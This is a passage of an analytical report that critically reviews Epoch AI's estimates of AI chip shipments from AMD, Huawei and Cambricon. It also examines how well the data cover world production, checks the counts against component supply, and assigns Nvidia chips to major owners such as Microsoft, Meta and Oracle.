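Like Nvidia, AMD sells its AI chips, called Instinct, to many customers. Its quarterly accounts report data-centre revenue, but that figure also includes EPYC, AMD's ordinary server processors, and AMD doesn't regularly separate the two. Epoch AI's estimate depends mainly on AMD's statement that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024. AMD also said its MI300 chips brought in more than $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. Epoch estimated the other quarters so that AI chips' share of data-centre revenue rises steadily and the year totals $5 billion.

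| Quarter | Data-centre revenue | AI chips' share | AI chip revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | $2.34 billion | 30% | $0.7 billion | assumed |
| Q2 2024 | $2.83 billion | 36% | $1.0 billion | disclosed |
| Q3 2024 | $3.55 billion | 42% | $1.5 billion | interpolated |
| Q4 2024 | $3.86 billion | 47% | $1.8 billion | interpolated |
| Q1 2025 | $3.67 billion | 35–45% | $1.3–1.7 billion | estimated |
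| Q2 2025 | $3.24 billion | 25–40% | $0.8–1.3 billion | estimated |
| Q3 2025 | $4.34 billion | 40–53% | $1.7–2.4 billion | estimated |

An error in one of the interpolated quarters would move chips from one quarter to another without changing the total for 2024. The 2025 figures have no annual total to constrain them. Epoch lowered the AI share for the first half of 2025 because demand for the new MI325X was weak and because the United States blocked exports of the MI308, a version for China, in April. AMD took a charge of about $800 million because of the export block. The share recovers in the third quarter, when the MI350 series arrived. The low and high revenue estimates for the three quarters add up to $3.8 billion and $5.4 billion, a range of about 17% either way that doesn't include uncertainty about chip prices.

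Of the chips behind AMD's $5 billion total for 2024, about 44,500 were MI300As for El Capitan, a US government supercomputer. Epoch calculates from the machine's cost that these sold for $6,000 to $7,500 each, or $0.3 billion in total. If the remaining $4.7 billion all came from the MI300X, which sold for $10,000 to $15,000, AMD shipped about 385,000 of them. That makes roughly 430,000 AI chips for the year, with a range from 360,000 if the MI300X sold for $15,000 to 515,000 if it sold for $10,000. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* used an outside estimate of 400,000 MI300s, which is close but may well have started from the same $5 billion.

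The mix of models is a bigger problem for 2025, when AMD sold an old and a new generation at very different prices. Revenue of $2 billion could represent about 85,000 MI350Xs at $23,500 each or about 140,000 MI325Xs at about $14,000. Epoch assumes, based on AMD's comments about the MI350 launch, that the series quickly accounted for most of the revenue, but AMD has not published the split.

### Huawei: what counts as a Huawei chip

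Epoch AI estimates shipments of Huawei's Ascend chips by comparing counts from analysts, the press and the US government, rather than building its own sales model. Most of the counts for 2024 were similar. The news site 36Kr put shipments of the Ascend 910B at about 400,000, and SemiAnalysis and the research firm Bernstein both said 450,000, although the Financial Times reported only 200,000. SemiAnalysis also estimated shipments of the new 910C at 50,000. Epoch settled on 400,000 for the 910B and 50,000 for the 910C.

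The counts for 2025 differ much more. The last column below shows each count as computing capacity, using the ratings implied by Epoch's totals (about 0.35 H100e for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C).

| Source | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | Total | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | not separated | not separated | 200,000 | 70,000–150,000 H100e |
| Bloomberg | not given | 300,000 | – | 230,000 H100e (910C only) |
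| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 390,000 H100e |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 550,000 H100e |
| Epoch AI's choice | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 H100e |

Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department's figure may be so low because it covers only chips made entirely within China. A teardown found that the 910C contained processor dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Epoch AI, and Huawei used up much of a stockpile of such parts in 2025. SemiAnalysis would count a chip with foreign parts as a Huawei chip, but an official estimating what China can produce without imports might not, so both numbers could be correct. Bloomberg's count looks low partly because it leaves out the 910B, but even its count for the 910C alone is less than half of SemiAnalysis's.

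Physical evidence makes the Commerce Department's count of 200,000 hard to accept as a total for all the chips Huawei made in 2025. The Horinger campus had an estimated 81,000 H100e by late 2026, which would be at least half of Huawei's 2025 output on that count. The count could still be right, since some of the campus's chips may date from other years, but Huawei also has other customers and sites.

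Epoch chose a figure close to SemiAnalysis's because SemiAnalysis specialises in semiconductors and its estimate is far more detailed than the others. SemiAnalysis models Ascend output from the capacity of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. In its baseline scenario, Ascend dies would need at most 20,000 wafers a month. SMIC's advanced capacity at the end of 2025 was at least 45,000 wafers a month, so the supply of processor dies was unlikely to limit production. A high count is therefore possible but not proven, because chips also need memory.

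Epoch's estimate for Huawei relies mainly on SemiAnalysis. It gives 530,000 H100e for 2025, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. Bernstein's count comes to about 390,000 H100e, which is below that interval, even though Bernstein counts only 13% fewer chips in total. The difference is mostly because Bernstein counts far fewer of the more powerful 910C. Epoch's interval is reasonable if SemiAnalysis is roughly right, but it is narrower than the disagreement among informed analysts.

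For 2026, Epoch AI made its own estimate by working out how many chips Huawei's memory supply could support.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | ordinary low-power memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million |

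Epoch's total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. The match is weaker evidence for the estimate than it appears, because half of Epoch's total comes from a Tom's Hardware report that Huawei planned 750,000 units of the 950PR. Reports of Huawei's plans are likely to agree whether or not Huawei carries them out.

Epoch's total for Huawei's output in 2026 is 1.5 million chips, 88% more than its count for 2025. Computing capacity rises by only 66%, to 880,000 H100 equivalents, because the 950 series is rated at about half an H100 and the 910C at more than three-quarters. The total also depends heavily on which chips are counted, and this will matter in future disputes. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM gives 240,000, and adding those with ordinary memory that Chinese firms could supply gives 990,000.

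### Cambricon: published unit numbers

Cambricon, listed in Shanghai, is the only one of the five whose annual report states how many units it made and sold. In 2025 it produced 127,673 and sold 117,436, across all its products. The report also gives the growth rates, which makes it possible to work out the previous year:

- Production grew 409.84%, so output in 2024 was 127,673 ÷ 5.0984 ≈ 25,042 units.
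- Sales grew 201.57%, so sales in 2024 were 117,436 ÷ 3.0157 ≈ 38,900 units.

Epoch AI treats the 25,042 units as Siyuan 590s, the AI chips that bring in almost all of Cambricon's revenue. It counts the other 13,900 or so units sold in 2024 as edge chips, which are small processors for devices outside data centres. Edge products earned 6.54 million yuan that year, or about 471 yuan ($65) per chip, a plausible price for a small processor but far too low for an AI chip.

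For 2025, Epoch assumes that edge chips still cost 471 yuan each. Edge chip revenue of 3.39 million yuan then represents about 7,200 chips, which leaves roughly 110,200 Siyuan 590s out of the 117,436 units Cambricon sold. Even if Cambricon sold twice as many edge chips, the AI chip count would only fall to about 103,000, and it cannot exceed the 117,436 total.

The 2024 figure of 25,042 Siyuan 590s is less certain, because the production number also covers all products. Cambricon made fewer 590s than that if it made any edge chips that year, but it may have sold more if it also sold 590s made earlier. Two other pieces of evidence suggest that the figure is about right. Independent estimates put shipments at 25,000 to 26,000. ByteDance also reportedly bought about 20,000 of the chips, or 80% of 25,042, and it is widely thought to be the customer that provided 79.1% of Cambricon's revenue.

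Dividing Cambricon's revenue from data-centre products by these counts gives an average price per chip of about 46,600 yuan in 2024 and 58,800 yuan in 2025. The 26% increase is large, but there are good reasons for it. In 2024 ByteDance was taking a risk on an unproven chip and could bargain for a discount. In 2025 the H20 ban removed one of the main alternatives, and Cambricon gained four new large customers. Press reports from September 2025 gave a market price of 60,000 to 80,000 yuan, slightly above the calculated 2025 average, which is consistent with the biggest buyers paying less.

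The count of these chips is probably right to within 6 or 7%, but their conversion to H100e could be about a quarter too low. Epoch uses a reported 8-bit rating of 512 trillion operations per second, or 0.26 H100e per chip, which makes the 2025 chips equal to about 28,500 H100e. Other reports give a 16-bit rating of 345 trillion. If the 8-bit rating is twice that, as Epoch assumes for Huawei's 910C, each chip would equal 0.35 H100e and the total would be about 38,000.

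Cambricon's target for 2026 is far higher, at 500,000 units. According to Bloomberg, up to 300,000 of them would be the Siyuan 590 and its successor, the 690. The target is weak evidence of what Cambricon will deliver, since the 690 was not expected to enter large-scale production until the second half of the year.

### The five estimates ranked

Amazon's figure ranks just below Cambricon's because it is a single number with an unclear definition. Google and AMD are harder to rank against each other. Google comes third because Broadcom has disclosed what share of its AI revenue comes from custom chips, whereas AMD's split for 2025 is largely an inference.

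| Rank | Designer | Estimate | Strongest evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cambricon | 110,000 Siyuan 590s in 2025 | Units sold, from the annual report | Computing speed of the chip |
| 2 | Amazon | 1.4 million Trainium2s by the end of 2025 | Amazon's own total | No volumes for Trainium3 or older chips |
| 3 | Google | 800,000 TPUs in Q3 2026 | Broadcom's custom-chip revenue | Broadcom's margin and the mix of TPU versions |
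| 4 | AMD | about 430,000 Instinct chips in 2024 | AMD's revenue total for 2024 | No disclosed split between AI chips and processors in 2025 |
| 5 | Huawei | 800,000 Ascends in 2025 | SemiAnalysis's production model | Outside counts from 200,000 to 805,000 |

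## What share of world production the sales data cover

Epoch AI's sales dataset covers six chip designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon. Epoch thinks all other designers together probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. The six had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, so if that is right, the others account for less than about 2.2 million H100e.

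Epoch bases the claim partly on industry estimates and the supply of components, and partly on research into individual companies that it calls "relatively limited and shallow in most cases". It also relies on tacit knowledge, reasoning that people in the field would be hearing more about any other company that had reached the scale of AMD or Amazon's Trainium. This is a reasonable argument against one large unknown designer, but a weaker one against several medium-sized ones. Amazon's Trainium2 fleet was about 920,000 H100e, or 5% of the tracked total. Three designers slightly smaller than that would together exceed the 10% limit, and each could be less prominent than Amazon.

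### The designers left out

Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips. Most were probably older versions with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Omdia's count of about 1.5 million in-house chips for Meta in 2024 alone was therefore probably far too high.

Intel missed its 2024 sales target of $500 million for its Gaudi chips. For 2025 it forecast about $3 billion in sales from 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3s, each with specifications roughly equal to an H100's. Epoch doubts that Intel met that forecast, because it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory in mid-2025. Groq, a start-up whose chips are designed for fast responses, told investors to expect $500 million in revenue in 2025.

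These figures are enough for a deliberately generous estimate:

| Designer | Assumption | H100e through 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1 million MTIA chips, each worth a fifth of an H100 | 200,000 |
| Intel | both sales targets met | 290,000 |
| Groq | $500 million of chips, as cheap per H100e as Google's TPUv7 | 100,000 |
| Other Chinese designers | as much as Huawei in 2024 and 2025 combined | 710,000 |
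| Total | | 1.3 million |

The Chinese row is the least certain. Baidu, Alibaba and others design their own AI chips, but Huawei and Cambricon are the only Chinese designers for which Epoch gives figures. The generous total still leaves about 900,000 H100e for Microsoft's Maia chips, the start-ups Cerebras and SambaNova, and anyone else. That is almost as much as Amazon's Trainium2 fleet, so the claim looks sound for the end of 2025.

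The coverage estimate is less certain for chips shipped in 2026. Meta has launched a newer chip, the MTIA 300, and Cerebras has signed a major deal with OpenAI. Nvidia has in effect acquired Groq and may absorb its products. Groq's future sales could then appear in Nvidia's revenue, where the sales model would wrongly count them as sales of Nvidia's own chips.

Broadcom makes custom chips for Meta and others as well as Google's TPUs, so its accounts give a rough indication of how much the designers omitted from the sales data have grown. If the 800,000 TPUs of the third quarter of 2026 cost $12,000 each, other chips brought in $2.6 billion to $5.4 billion of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue, depending on which of its quarters is used for the comparison. In all of 2025, Broadcom's other custom-chip customers spent only about $1 billion.

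If those other chips cost the same as TPUs for a given speed, they would add 0.5 to 1.1 million H100e in a quarter. Nvidia and Google together shipped at least 7 million, so the omitted chips could make up 7–14% of that quarter's new compute. This estimate is sensitive to the average TPU price, and a price of $15,000 would reduce the lower figure almost to zero. The claim is also about the whole stock, which changes only gradually over a few quarters. It probably still holds, but by a smaller margin than at the end of 2025.

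### Gaming cards and chips from before 2022

Epoch leaves out chips that vendors don't sell for data centres. It reasons that gaming cards and similar products matter little because close to 90% of Nvidia's recent revenue comes from its data-centre business. But revenue is a poor guide to computing power. Google's TPUv7 costs less than a third as much per H100e as Nvidia's B300. If Nvidia's other products were as cheap per H100e as the TPUv7, their total rated speed would be more than a third that of its data-centre chips. A better reason to exclude them is that they are less suitable for large AI workloads, so the under-10% claim should be read as applying only to data-centre chips.

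Older chips are a smaller omission. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* starts in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for most others. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI, so each year's sales are about 1.3 times the stock at the start of the year. Nvidia sold about 300,000 H100e from February 2022 to January 2023, based on You and Owen's figures, which implies an earlier stock of roughly 230,000. That is under 2% of the 13 million H100e that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025.

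### Checking the count against the supply of components

If Epoch had counted far too many chips, they would have needed more parts than the world produced. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists this kind of cross-check among the purposes of the AI Chip Components dataset, which Epoch released in May 2026. The dataset covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon from the start of 2024 to the end of 2025. It converts their chips into three scarce inputs:

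- logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × share of dies that work × packaging yield)
- CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)
- HBM in dollars = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

Packaging yield, the share of packages that work, appears in all three formulas because a failed package usually ruins the processor and memory inside it.

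Take the roughly 615,000 B300s that Nvidia sold in the quarter to 26 October 2025. Each has 288 gigabytes of HBM. With memory at $15 a gigabyte and a packaging yield of 95%, both round assumptions, the B300s needed:

615,000 × 288 × $15 ÷ 0.95 ≈ $2.8 billion of HBM

The B200s and Hopper chips sold in the same quarter bring the total to about $4.0 billion.

Comparing this with supply requires knowing when the memory was used. Epoch AI assigns two-thirds of the packaging and memory in a quarter's chips to the previous quarter and one-third to the same quarter, to allow for the 8-week lead time. For logic wafers, its methodology uses a lead time of 10 weeks (the dataset's FAQ gives 12) and assigns 77% to the previous quarter.

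With an 8-week lag, the memory in the example's chips came from HBM supplied between about June and August. The world HBM market was $7.9 billion in the second quarter and $9.5 billion in the third, which implies about $9.0 billion for those three months. The memory in the chips Nvidia sold therefore accounts for about 45% of that total.

Epoch puts Nvidia's share for all of 2025 at 69%. Much of the difference is presumably memory that Nvidia had bought but not yet sold in a chip. At the end of January 2026, Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory, valued at cost: $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of unfinished products and $8.8 billion of finished ones. To convert these balances into components, Epoch has to make further guesses, such as that HBM makes up 30–70% of the raw materials for AI chips. It also adds back 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that Nvidia had built but could not sell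 after the April 2025 export ban.

The figures for world supply are also estimates. TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch uses analysts' benchmarks of 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 a year later. The average of the midpoints is 53,750 a month, or 645,000 for 2025. Epoch estimates that Nvidia used 377,000 of those wafers, or 58%. For HBM, Epoch relies on Micron's statements about market size. For logic, it divides TSMC's wafer revenue by estimated prices, then scales up for the roughly 10% of capacity that other manufacturers own.

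| Component | World supply in 2025 | Nvidia's share | Share of all four designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | about 645,000 wafers | 58% | 87% |
| HBM | $35 billion | 69% | 90% |
| Advanced logic (3–5 nm) | about 3.8 million wafers | 7% | 10% |

In an earlier version of the analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the four designers accounted for over 90% of both CoWoS and HBM and about 12% of logic. It assumed a 16-week lag for logic and calculated CoWoS supply over an earlier period, which gave only 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. Choices like these can shift the result by several percentage points, which matters when judging whether the remaining share is above or below 10%.

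### Why leftover supply is not a count of missing chips

The four designers' chips account for all but about 13% of CoWoS capacity and 10% of HBM in 2025. Other designers did not necessarily make 10–13% of the world's AI chips, because TSMC may not have used all its capacity, Google's and Amazon's manufacturing partners may have held parts that Epoch doesn't model, and the estimates could be wrong. The four designers used 94% of CoWoS supply at the low end of the capacity benchmarks and 81% at the high end, so uncertainty about capacity alone means the remainder could be anywhere from 6% to 19%.

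Some of the leftover also went into chips that the sales dataset does include, since Huawei and Cambricon, as Epoch AI points out, are not among the designers in the components dataset. The effect was largest in the last quarter of 2024, when 36% of HBM supply, or about $2.65 billion, went to buyers other than the four. Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before American export controls took effect, and SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped them about 7 million stacks in December alone. An Ascend 910B uses four stacks, so this was enough for 1.75 million chips, more than twice the number of Ascends of all kinds that Epoch counts for 2025. Huawei could use memory left over in 2024 in chips that the sales dataset counts a year or two later.

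The check also misses chips that don't use these components. Groq and Cerebras chips use memory built into the processor instead of HBM, and Huawei's 950PR uses ordinary low-power memory. Logic wafer production can't serve as a check on these chips, because phones and computers use so many of the same wafers. Apple alone probably uses more of TSMC's 3 nm wafers than all four AI chip designers combined.

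The check would not have caught Epoch's largest known overcount. In January 2026, Epoch's count of Trainium2s was 1.1 million too high. Amazon's actual deliveries in 2025 were also about 1.1 million, and these chips used about 6% of HBM supply and 7% of CoWoS supply. Adding the overcount to 2025 would have doubled those shares and raised the four designers' totals to about 96% of HBM and 94% of CoWoS, both still within supply.

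The best supply-side evidence comes from periods of shortage. The four designers used an estimated 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the next, so other designers that depended on it could have made few chips. Epoch warns that the 99% figure is sensitive to its timing assumptions. HBM was similarly scarce in the last quarter of 2025, when the four used 97% of it. These figures make it unlikely that a large unknown maker of HBM-based chips exists outside China.

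### Chips not yet installed, no longer working or not yet sold

A chip in the sales count may still be with a server maker or waiting to be installed. This delay matters because the stock is growing fast, having tripled in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate. If chips took six weeks on average to start running, only about 88% of the stock would have been in use at the end of the year. With a three-month delay, the figure would be 76%, or about 15 million H100e out of 20 million. The delay could therefore affect an estimate of usable compute more than all the omitted designers do. Epoch allows for such a delay when it estimates how much compute OpenAI uses, but its sales totals are meant to count delivered chips.

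Epoch AI assumes that chips typically last three to six years but never removes retired chips from its total, which inflates it. Even if every Nvidia chip sold in 2022 had been scrapped by the end of 2025, Nvidia's total would be only about 2% too high, roughly offsetting the omission of earlier chips. Failures among newer chips would have a larger effect because, by Epoch's growth figures, chips less than two years old made up about 91% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. If 5% of them had failed, the total would be nearly 5% too high.

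The sales count excludes unsold chips. Nvidia reportedly held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025 that it probably intended to sell in China. If AI chips made up three-quarters of its finished inventory by value, the remaining AI chips could have included about 550,000 Blackwell chips at a production cost of around $7,500 each. Together, these chips would amount to about 2.1 million H100e, nearly as much as all the omitted designers could account for if their share is under 10%, as claimed. Excluding unsold chips is correct when counting the compute that customers have, but it understates what the industry has produced.

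Sales data already include smuggled chips, because Nvidia booked their sale before they were smuggled. Epoch AI's estimate that 660,000 H100e were smuggled into China through 2025 therefore affects how much compute is attributed to each country, but not the world total.

### How independent the checks are

Epoch AI compares its component estimates with several outside figures, and most match well. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, against Epoch's 187,000. TrendForce put Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 68%, against Epoch's 69%. SemiWiki, a semiconductor news site, attributed 13% of CoWoS demand to Google and 8% to AMD, also close to Epoch's results.

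However, SemiWiki and TrendForce are also sources for the CoWoS capacity figures that Epoch divides by. The number of chips comes from the sales dataset that the comparison is supposed to test. JP Morgan doesn't publish its method and may well have started from the same Nvidia accounts.

SemiAnalysis influences even more of the estimates. Its work informs Epoch's Nvidia prices, the timing of Trainium2 deliveries and most of the Huawei count. Epoch also uses it to corroborate Cambricon's sales and to check the number of TSMC's 3 nm wafers, where Epoch's estimates for 2025 are 4–13% higher. If SemiAnalysis were systematically wrong about production in Asia, several of these estimates would be wrong but still agree with one another.

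JP Morgan puts Broadcom's 2025 use of CoWoS wafers at 96,000, while Epoch puts the number used for Google's TPUs at 81,000. Epoch suggests that JP Morgan's figure may include custom chips for other customers, such as Meta. If that explains the whole difference, those chips took about 2% of CoWoS capacity, which supports the view that they were still a small omission in 2025.

Companies' own figures are the most independent evidence. Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20 inventory. At Epoch AI's estimated production cost, that is 600,000–700,000 chips, the same range as separate press reports, which is good support for the cost model. But Epoch AI removed about 720,000 H100e from the sales total because of Amazon's disclosure, and added about 1 million when it revised the TPU mix. Each correction was a third to a half of the 2.2 million H100e allowed for omitted designers, so errors about the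 designers Epoch AI tracks are at least as serious a concern as the designers it leaves out.

### Coverage figures side by side

The coverage figures for different datasets are shares of different totals. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports coverage of 10–20%, which is the share of the world's cluster performance that its team could find by searching for individual systems. The sales data cover far more because they include chips whose location is unknown.

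Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put coverage at 44% across 86 sites in September 2026, and that share reached 46% by December. Both figures are shares of the world total in the sales data, which leave out some chip designers. If those designers held 10% of the world's compute and none of their chips were at the listed sites, the December figure would fall to about 41%.

| Dataset | Coverage | Share of what |
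|---|---|---|
| AI Chip Sales | probably over 90% | Computing power of all data-centre AI chips sold |
| AI Chip Owners | same chips as AI Chip Sales, with a "significant minority" assigned to unnamed owners | Computing power of all data-centre AI chips sold |
| AI Chip Components | 87% of CoWoS, 90% of HBM, 10% of advanced logic | World supply of each component in 2025 |
| GPU Clusters | 10–20% | Performance of all AI clusters, early 2025 |
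| Frontier Data Centers (now AI Data Centers) | 46% (90% interval 30–79%) | World AI compute in December 2026, based on the sales data |
| AI Chip Users | five developers | Not a share of a world total |

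## Assigning chips to the companies that own them, April 2026

On 6 April 2026, Epoch AI released its AI Chip Owners dataset, which divides the chips in the sales dataset among the companies that control them. According to Epoch AI's *Records*, users can look up each owner's running total, by type of chip or by designer, or the chips it acquired in a given quarter.

Some chips are easy to assign. Epoch assigns every TPU delivered through 2025 to Google, every Trainium chip to Amazon and every Huawei chip to Chinese companies as a group. Most of the work goes into Nvidia's chips, because they account for about 13 million of the world's 20 million H100e and Nvidia doesn't publish its sales by customer.

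### Nvidia's statements about its largest customers

In most quarters Nvidia has told investors roughly how much of its data-centre revenue came from its largest buyers.

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's term | Share of data-centre revenue | Companies, as Epoch reads the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | cloud service providers | about 45% | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle |
| January 2025 | large cloud service providers | about 50% | the same four |
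| April 2025 | large cloud service providers | just under 50% | the same four |
| July 2025 | large cloud service providers | about 50% | the same four |
| January 2026 | hyperscalers | slightly over 50% | the same four and Meta |

The listed share is about half from January 2025 on, but the last row covers one more company, Meta. Nvidia's figures for cloud providers exclude Meta because it has no cloud business, but Nvidia's finance chief said the figure for the quarter to January 2026 covered the top five customers. In mid-2025 the four cloud companies accounted for about 50%, which implies around 60% with Meta included. The five companies' combined share must therefore have fallen by several points by the January quarter, and Nvidia said its other customers led growth that quarter. Epoch AI lowered the five shares for that quarter until they added up to 53%.

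Epoch also assumes that these percentages include chips that the cloud companies buy through server makers. Nvidia gives the figures to show how much it depends on a few customers, so counting only direct sales would mislead investors. Direct sales to these companies could also hardly reach 50%, because so much of Nvidia's hardware passes through intermediaries.

### Dividing the half among its buyers

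Epoch relies on two analyst firms to assign chips to individual companies. Bloomberg estimated each buyer's share of Nvidia's total revenue, and Omdia counted the Hopper chips each buyer bought in 2024.

| Company | Bloomberg, August 2024 | Bloomberg, through January 2025 | Omdia, Hopper chips | Omdia, as a share | Epoch's synthesis | Share of data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 19% | 485,000 | 18% | 19% | 21% |
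| Meta | 10% | 9.3% | 224,000 | 8.4% | 9.5% | 11% |
| Amazon | 6% | 7.5% | 196,000 | 7.4% | 7% | 8% |
| Google | 7% | 5.6% | 169,000 | 6.3% | 7% | 8% |
| Oracle | – | – | 125,000 | 4.7% | – | about 5% |

To turn Omdia's counts into shares, Epoch assumed that the five companies together provided 45% of Nvidia's total revenue. Microsoft bought 485,000 of their 1.2 million chips, or 40%, so its share of Nvidia's revenue was 40% of 45%, or 18%. Epoch chose the 45% to be consistent with Bloomberg's figures, so Omdia and Bloomberg agree independently only on how purchases were split among the buyers. Dividing Omdia's counts by Epoch's own total for Nvidia would have been risky, because Omdia's total was much lower than Epoch's and may have covered only part of the year.

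Epoch calculates the last column by dividing its synthesis by 0.88, because data-centre products made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. Microsoft's 19% becomes 21.6%, which Epoch reports as 21%.

Epoch AI describes its synthesis as rounded averages, but the 7% of Nvidia's sales it assigns to Google equals the highest of the three estimates, which average 6.3%. The difference is less than one percentage point and matters little for Google, which gets most of its compute from TPUs.

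Two adjustments turn a share of revenue into a number of chips. American hyperscalers have no use for the slower chips Nvidia made for China, so Epoch excludes those. Hyperscalers also get servers for 5–10% less than neoclouds do, according to SemiAnalysis, so a dollar from Microsoft buys more chips than the average dollar does:

extra chips per dollar = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

Here h is the hyperscalers' share of the market and d is their discount. With h at 50%, the result is 1.03 for a 5% discount and 1.06 for a 10% discount.

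In the quarter to October 2025, for example, Nvidia sold about 1.04 million chips other than H20s. Multiplying this by Microsoft's 21% share of the revenue and a price factor of 1.04 gives about 228,000 chips for Microsoft, or 550,000 H100e. The estimate assumes that Microsoft bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China. If its mix included more of the newest chips, its compute would be higher than estimated.

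For AMD's chips, Epoch AI has only Omdia's 2024 estimates, which put Meta's share of MI300X sales at about 50%, Microsoft's at 30% and Oracle's at just over 10%. Epoch treats the Meta and Microsoft shares as high-end estimates because two buyers rarely account for 80% of a market. For 2025, it uses a range of 30% to 60% for Meta's share.

### Meta's share and its capital expenditure

The analysts' estimates end in January 2025, but Nvidia sold more than twice as much computing power in 2025 as in all previous years combined. Epoch AI checked whether the old shares still applied by comparing them with the companies' capital expenditure. The comparison works best for Meta and Microsoft, which rely mainly on Nvidia for AI chips.

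Meta's capital expenditure was $72 billion in 2025. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in nearly the same twelve months was about $194 billion. If Meta still accounted for 11% of that revenue, it spent about $21 billion with Nvidia, or 30% of its capital expenditure. By Epoch's calculation, that would be a smaller proportion than in 2024, which seems wrong for a company whose spending was growing because of AI. If Meta accounted for 13%, it spent about $25 billion, or 35% of its capital expenditure, slightly more than the 2024 proportion. Epoch therefore raised Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue to about 13%. It left Microsoft's share at 21% because the resulting ratio to capital expenditure looked reasonable.

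An older statement by Meta fits the higher figure. Meta's unconfirmed plan for 2024 included 340,000 new Hopper chips, or 12.5% of the roughly 2.7 million that Epoch estimates Nvidia sold that year. However, Omdia's count of Meta's Hopper purchases in 2024 is only two-thirds of the planned number.

The case for 13% is still fairly weak. When Epoch estimated Nvidia purchases directly from capital expenditure, it got about 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft. The increase to 13% therefore depends on expecting chips to take up a growing share of Meta's spending, which may not be true in a year when a company builds many data centres and fills them later. Nvidia's own statements are little help because they exclude Meta until the last quarter.

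Meta's exact share of Nvidia's sales has little effect on the estimate of its chip stock. Nvidia sold about 9 million H100e in 2025, so raising that share by two percentage points adds roughly 190,000 H100e, or about 8% of Meta's total.

### Oracle, Amazon and Google

Oracle's share of Nvidia's revenue is harder to estimate because few analysts covered the company before it became one of OpenAI's main suppliers. Epoch AI put the share at 7–8%. Oracle spent about $35 billion on capital expenditure in the four quarters to November 2025, up from $11 billion in 2024. That is about half of Meta's spending, which alone would suggest a share of 6% or 7%. Epoch AI's estimate is higher because Oracle leases its data centres and told investors that the "vast majority" of its capital expenditure goes on equipment rather than land or buildings.

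The Stargate site in Abilene provides a rough check on this estimate. A 7–8% share means Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. Abilene, its largest project, had about 250,000 H100e by September, so about half of Oracle's new chips went there. This is plausible for a company with one dominant customer and several others. A Financial Times report that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 chips for the site is less useful, because racks of these chips usually cost less than $50,000 per chip, or about $20 billion in total. The $40 billion probably also covers other equipment or a later expansion.

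Capital expenditure is a poor guide to how much Amazon and Google spend on Nvidia chips. Amazon's includes warehouses, and both companies spend heavily on their own chips and the data centres for them. Google's capital expenditure was about $90 billion in 2025, $18 billion more than Meta's, yet Epoch thinks Google bought less from Nvidia than Meta did. This is possible because Google's TPUs alone cost $12–13 billion, and their servers, buildings and power equipment probably cost several times as much.

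Press reports provide a rough lower limit for Google's and Amazon's shares. In January 2025, The Information reported that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks, about 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the year. Buyers cancelled or delayed some of these orders because the racks overheated, but they presumably bought other Nvidia chips too. Epoch considers 15% too high for either Google or Amazon, because that would leave too little for Microsoft and Meta. Within these limits, Epoch moved one percentage point from Google to Amazon, following Bloomberg's latest figures. It then added about two points to each so that the four companies' total would reach the 50% that Nvidia had disclosed.

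These steps would put Amazon at 11% and Google at 9%, whereas Epoch AI summarises both as approximately 9%. The step-by-step figures fit Nvidia's disclosures better. With Microsoft at 21% and Oracle at 8%, the four cloud companies total 49%, compared with 47% if Amazon and Google have 9% each.

### Counting xAI and CoreWeave from their data centres

Epoch doesn't estimate a revenue share for xAI (now SpaceXAI). Nearly all the compute xAI owns is at two sites in the Memphis area, Colossus 1 and 2, which are already in Epoch's data-centre dataset. At the end of 2025, the two sites held about 550,000 H100e, about as much as Microsoft acquired from Nvidia in one quarter that year.

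This method counts most chips when they start running rather than when Nvidia delivers them, so it usually understates what xAI owns. Epoch made one exception, for B200s that reached Colossus 2 in autumn 2025 and that it thinks were switched on shortly afterward. The method also leaves out a smaller site in Atlanta with about 12,000 GPUs.

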